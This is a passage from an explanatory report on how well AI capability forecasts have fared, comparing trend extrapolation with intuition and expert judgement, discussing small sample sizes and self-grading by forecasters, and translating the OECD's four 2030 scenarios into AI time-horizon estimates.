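Trend forecasts have a better record than intuition on test scores over a year or two. The 2022 survey respondents mostly relied on intuition and were far too cautious. Forecasters predicting 2025 results often extended trends, and Epoch thinks they underestimated Cybench partly because some of them didn't do so. But trend forecasts have also been wrong, as when METR's seven-month doubling time proved too slow for 2026 and the S-curve fitted early that year put the plateau far too low. The forecaster still has to choose a curve and a starting date, so poor judgement can make a trend forecast wrong too.

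Alexander cites an analysis by the forecaster Vasco Grilo of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. Metaculus users beat Laplace's rule of succession, which uses only the past frequency of an event, by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on AI questions, an advantage about 70% as large. AI might be harder to predict than other subjects, or the site may have asked harder questions about AI.

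Far too few forecasts have resolved to show whether trend extrapolation is more accurate than expert judgement. If trend forecasts came closer to the truth 60% of the time, a researcher would need nearly 200 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Even if they came closer 80% of the time, the researcher would need about 20. The survey for 2025 had five tests, which are not fully independent because the same models take all of them and the scores tend to rise together.

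An informal tally of forecasts is less reliable than a small systematic one because people remember selectively. They repeat the forecast about the history essay but forget that, on the same list, researchers expected AI to fold laundry by 2021. They also remember the cases that support their views, such as clock speeds for critics of extrapolation and solar power for critics of caution. Fixed lists such as Grace's avoid this problem if someone scores every item.

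Forecasters also tend to grade themselves. Lifland and Kokotajlo chose which averages to use in grading their own predictions, and Cotra decided when her own biological-anchors forecast needed changing. All three published unflattering results, and Lifland and Kokotajlo released a spreadsheet with every prediction, so deliberate bias seems unlikely. But an independent judge who used the median of the individual predictions would have given AI 2027 a grade of 84% in February instead of 65%.

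Forecasts made decades ahead cannot yet be compared by track record, because almost none have reached their target dates. Those that have are old predictions of human-level AI that failed, and most were made without trend data or an agreed definition of success.

### Scenarios instead of a date

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, avoids naming a date. Its *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories Through 2030* (2026) sets out four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates, and treats all of them as plausible. The next table translates these scenarios into time horizons, which differ enormously. The calculation is this report's, not the OECD's, and starts from the 16-hour time horizon of April 2026 and a doubling time of 131 days.

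| Scenario | Assumption | 50% horizon at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | No further growth | 16 hours |
| Slows | Doubling takes twice as long | About 9 working months |
| Continues | Doubling time stays the same | Almost 80 working years |
| Accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Infinite by the formula from late 2029 |

Horizons continued to grow after April 2026, so a stall would now have to begin from a higher level. A median of 2042 or 2050 doesn't show this range, and a planner who prepares only for the median will be unprepared for most of it. The four scenarios, by contrast, cover almost anything that could happen by 2030, so nobody can score them unless forecasters assign a probability to each.
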